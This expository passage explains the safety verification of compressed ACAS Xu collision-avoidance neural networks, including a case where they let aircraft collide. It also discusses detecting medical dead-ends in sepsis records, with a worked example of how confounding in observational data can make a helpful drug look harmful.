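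There are 45 networks, one for each combination of a previous advisory and a range of times until vertical separation is lost. Each takes the remaining five variables as inputs and returns a score for each of five advisories. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,305 parameters, so all 45 have about 600,000 parameters in total. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports a 1,000-fold reduction in storage.

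A network with a small average error can still give the wrong advisory, because the choice depends on which cost is lowest. In the example above, the costs of climbing and waiting with two steps left are 0.18 and 0.16, so an error of 0.03 in either could reverse the choice. The networks in the 2018 work were therefore trained to select the same advisory as the table as well as to approximate its values. In simulation, they performed as well as the table.

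Simulation covers only the encounters that someone runs. Formal verification has to cover every combination of inputs in a chosen region, and these networks became a standard test for it. Most of this work checks one decision at a time. For example, a verifier might try to prove that a network always advises moving up when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. Such a proof can take a long time. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) sped up these checks by verifying much smaller networks and using a bound on how far their outputs could differ from those of the original networks. The result was inconclusive for nine of the 27 networks tested.

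Even if each decision is proved acceptable on its own, a sequence of them can still lead to a collision. In a head-on encounter, advice to turn left and advice to turn right may each be acceptable, but an aircraft that alternates between them every second will fly nearly straight ahead. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved the networks would avoid a collision from every starting state.

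Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested whole encounters. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. Rounding can create collisions that the real networks would avoid, so when a proof failed, they refined the grid and tried again. They eventually found encounters in which the networks let the aircraft collide even without rounding.

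This shows that a network can perform well on average in simulation and still make fatal errors. The networks copied an early prototype, so this is not a finding about ACAS Xa or the current ACAS Xu standard. Research continues on similar versions, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes its two test systems as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes compressing the tables with graphs of yes-or-no decisions instead of neural networks, and includes a method for verifying the result.

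### Medical dead-ends

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies value estimates to the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It defines a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. This is equivalent to the car being too close to the wall to stop.

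Two undiscounted values can express this idea. One is the lowest probability of death that any sequence of treatments could achieve, and the other is the highest probability of recovery. At a dead-end, the first is 1 and the second is 0. If every patient either dies or recovers, the exact values add up to 1, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.4 for the same patient cannot both be right. Estimates that add up to 1 can still both be wrong, especially if both are based on the same incomplete description of the patient.

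Fatemi and colleagues trained three separate networks, one to construct the patient's state from the records, one to discover dead-ends and one to confirm them. Under their proposed rule for choosing treatments, called treatment security, the more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead-end, the more often a doctor should avoid it. A warning about a treatment can come in time to help, but a correct flag on a dead-end, like a negative rescue value, comes too late for prevention. They report that some of the septic patients reached dead-ends and that doctors sometimes gave treatments that were not secure under the rule.

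### Why old records cannot settle whether a flag helps

A record covers only the treatment that the patient received, so if a flagged patient died, the record cannot show whether another treatment would have worked. Suppose 50 patients with the same readings received either drug A or drug B, and all of them died. The data would look the same whether the patients were beyond help or drug C would have saved them. The network's estimate for drug C would be an extrapolation, and the records contain no outcomes to check it against.

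Survivors are more informative. A patient who recovers after a flag was not in a dead-end, although another patient with the same readings but a worse unrecorded condition might have been. But if a flag means a 75% risk of death, a quarter of flagged patients should survive even when the estimate is exactly right. Interpreting the share of survivors who were flagged therefore requires knowing the risk level that triggers a flag.

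Doctors also act on information that never reaches the database, such as how a patient looks or what the family has said. This can make a helpful treatment seem harmful. Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but half look much sicker at the bedside. A drug reduces the death rate from 50% to 40% in the sicker half and from 10% to 5% in the others. Doctors give it to 80 of the 100 sicker patients and 20 of the rest. The records would then show a death rate of 33% among treated patients and 18% among untreated patients.

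| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 32 of 80 died | 10 of 20 died |
| Other patients | 1 of 20 died | 8 of 80 died |
| All patients | 33% died | 18% died |

The drug helps both groups, but a network that cannot distinguish them would wrongly learn that the drug raises the risk of death from 18% to 33%. More records from the same hospital would only reinforce this error. The 33% figure still correctly predicts the risk for treated patients as long as doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way. But it is wrong as a guide to treatment, because more patients would die if doctors withheld the drug in response.

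Decisions to stop treatment cause a similar error. If doctors withdraw life support from patients they consider hopeless, those patients die whether or not the judgement was right. A network trained on these deaths may classify the patients' state as a dead-end.

Researchers can reduce these errors by recording more of what doctors know, but they cannot tell from the records alone whether anything important is still missing. A randomised trial would avoid the problem by showing the flags to some medical teams and not to others, then comparing their patients' survival rates. With enough teams, the two groups would be alike on average in both recorded and unrecorded facts.
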